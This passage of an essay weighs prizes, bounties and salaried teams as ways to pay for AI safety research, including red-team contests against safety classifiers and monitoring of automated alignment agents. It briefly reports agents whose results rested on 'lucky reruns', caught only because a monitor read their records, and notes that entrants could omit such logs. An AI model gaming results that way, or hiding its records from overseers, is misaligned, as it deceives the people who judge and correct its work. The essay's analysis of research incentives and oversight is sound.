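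The first payment thus has to be lower than the cost of producing an entry, and that cost is falling. In the August experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours cost under $1,000, not counting the computers that trained the models. At that cost, sponsors would have to hold back almost all of the prize money. They could review the plans of entrants who can't wait for their money and give a few of them small grants for computing.

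Paying for refutations suits safety research well because a counterexample is easier to check than the original claim, but the claim must be precise. To refute a claim that a method makes deception less common, a challenger would have to show, on a fair sample of conversations within the range the claim covers, that the improvement is missing or much smaller than stated. One conversation in which a treated model still behaved badly would not be enough. Anthropic reports that the August methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, so anyone could find such a conversation.

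If nobody refutes a method, the sponsor also needs to know how hard people tried. A challenge period with three participants gives little evidence that the method is sound, whereas the February 2025 contest at least recorded 3,700 hours of attempts. Sponsors could ask challengers to log their failed attacks and pay them a small amount for new kinds of attack.

Sponsors should also ask to see how an entrant got its result. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which judges how the AI system produced it. A normal prize judges only the output. The 26 lucky reruns came to light because the monitor could read what the agents had done, and a prize entrant could easily omit those records. For a large award, the sponsor could run the entrant's agents on its own machines and keep the complete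 logs.

### Prizes, grants and salaried teams

Open contests buy a lot of effort for little money. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that people spent attacking its classifiers. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the same time would have cost $555,000. The rate was low partly because nearly all of the 339 participants earned nothing. Contests also attract unconventional entrants. Kahn reports that a lawyer from Melbourne did best in Gray Swan's original contest. But attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

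Salaried testers can work on systems that a company is not ready to show the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government teams tested several versions of its classifiers before release. The teams could report a weakness, wait for a fix and test again, without arguing about whether a partial success deserved a reward.

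Salaries and grants also suit work that has no score. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good measurements. Both experiments relied on people to design the measurements. In August, for example, the researchers read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting each test. A prize for the best score pays nothing for this work, although every award depends on it. It also pays nothing for looking for kinds of failure that nobody has yet measured.

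Salaried teams inside an AI company may hesitate to deliver bad news, so bounties are a useful check on them. A sponsor with $1 million for making models safer might spend half on people who build tests and assess the overall argument for safety, and the rest on bounties for finding failures and prizes for measurable improvements, paid after a delay. The sponsor should not offer a prize for proving that a model is safe, because the judges could not tell whether anyone had won.
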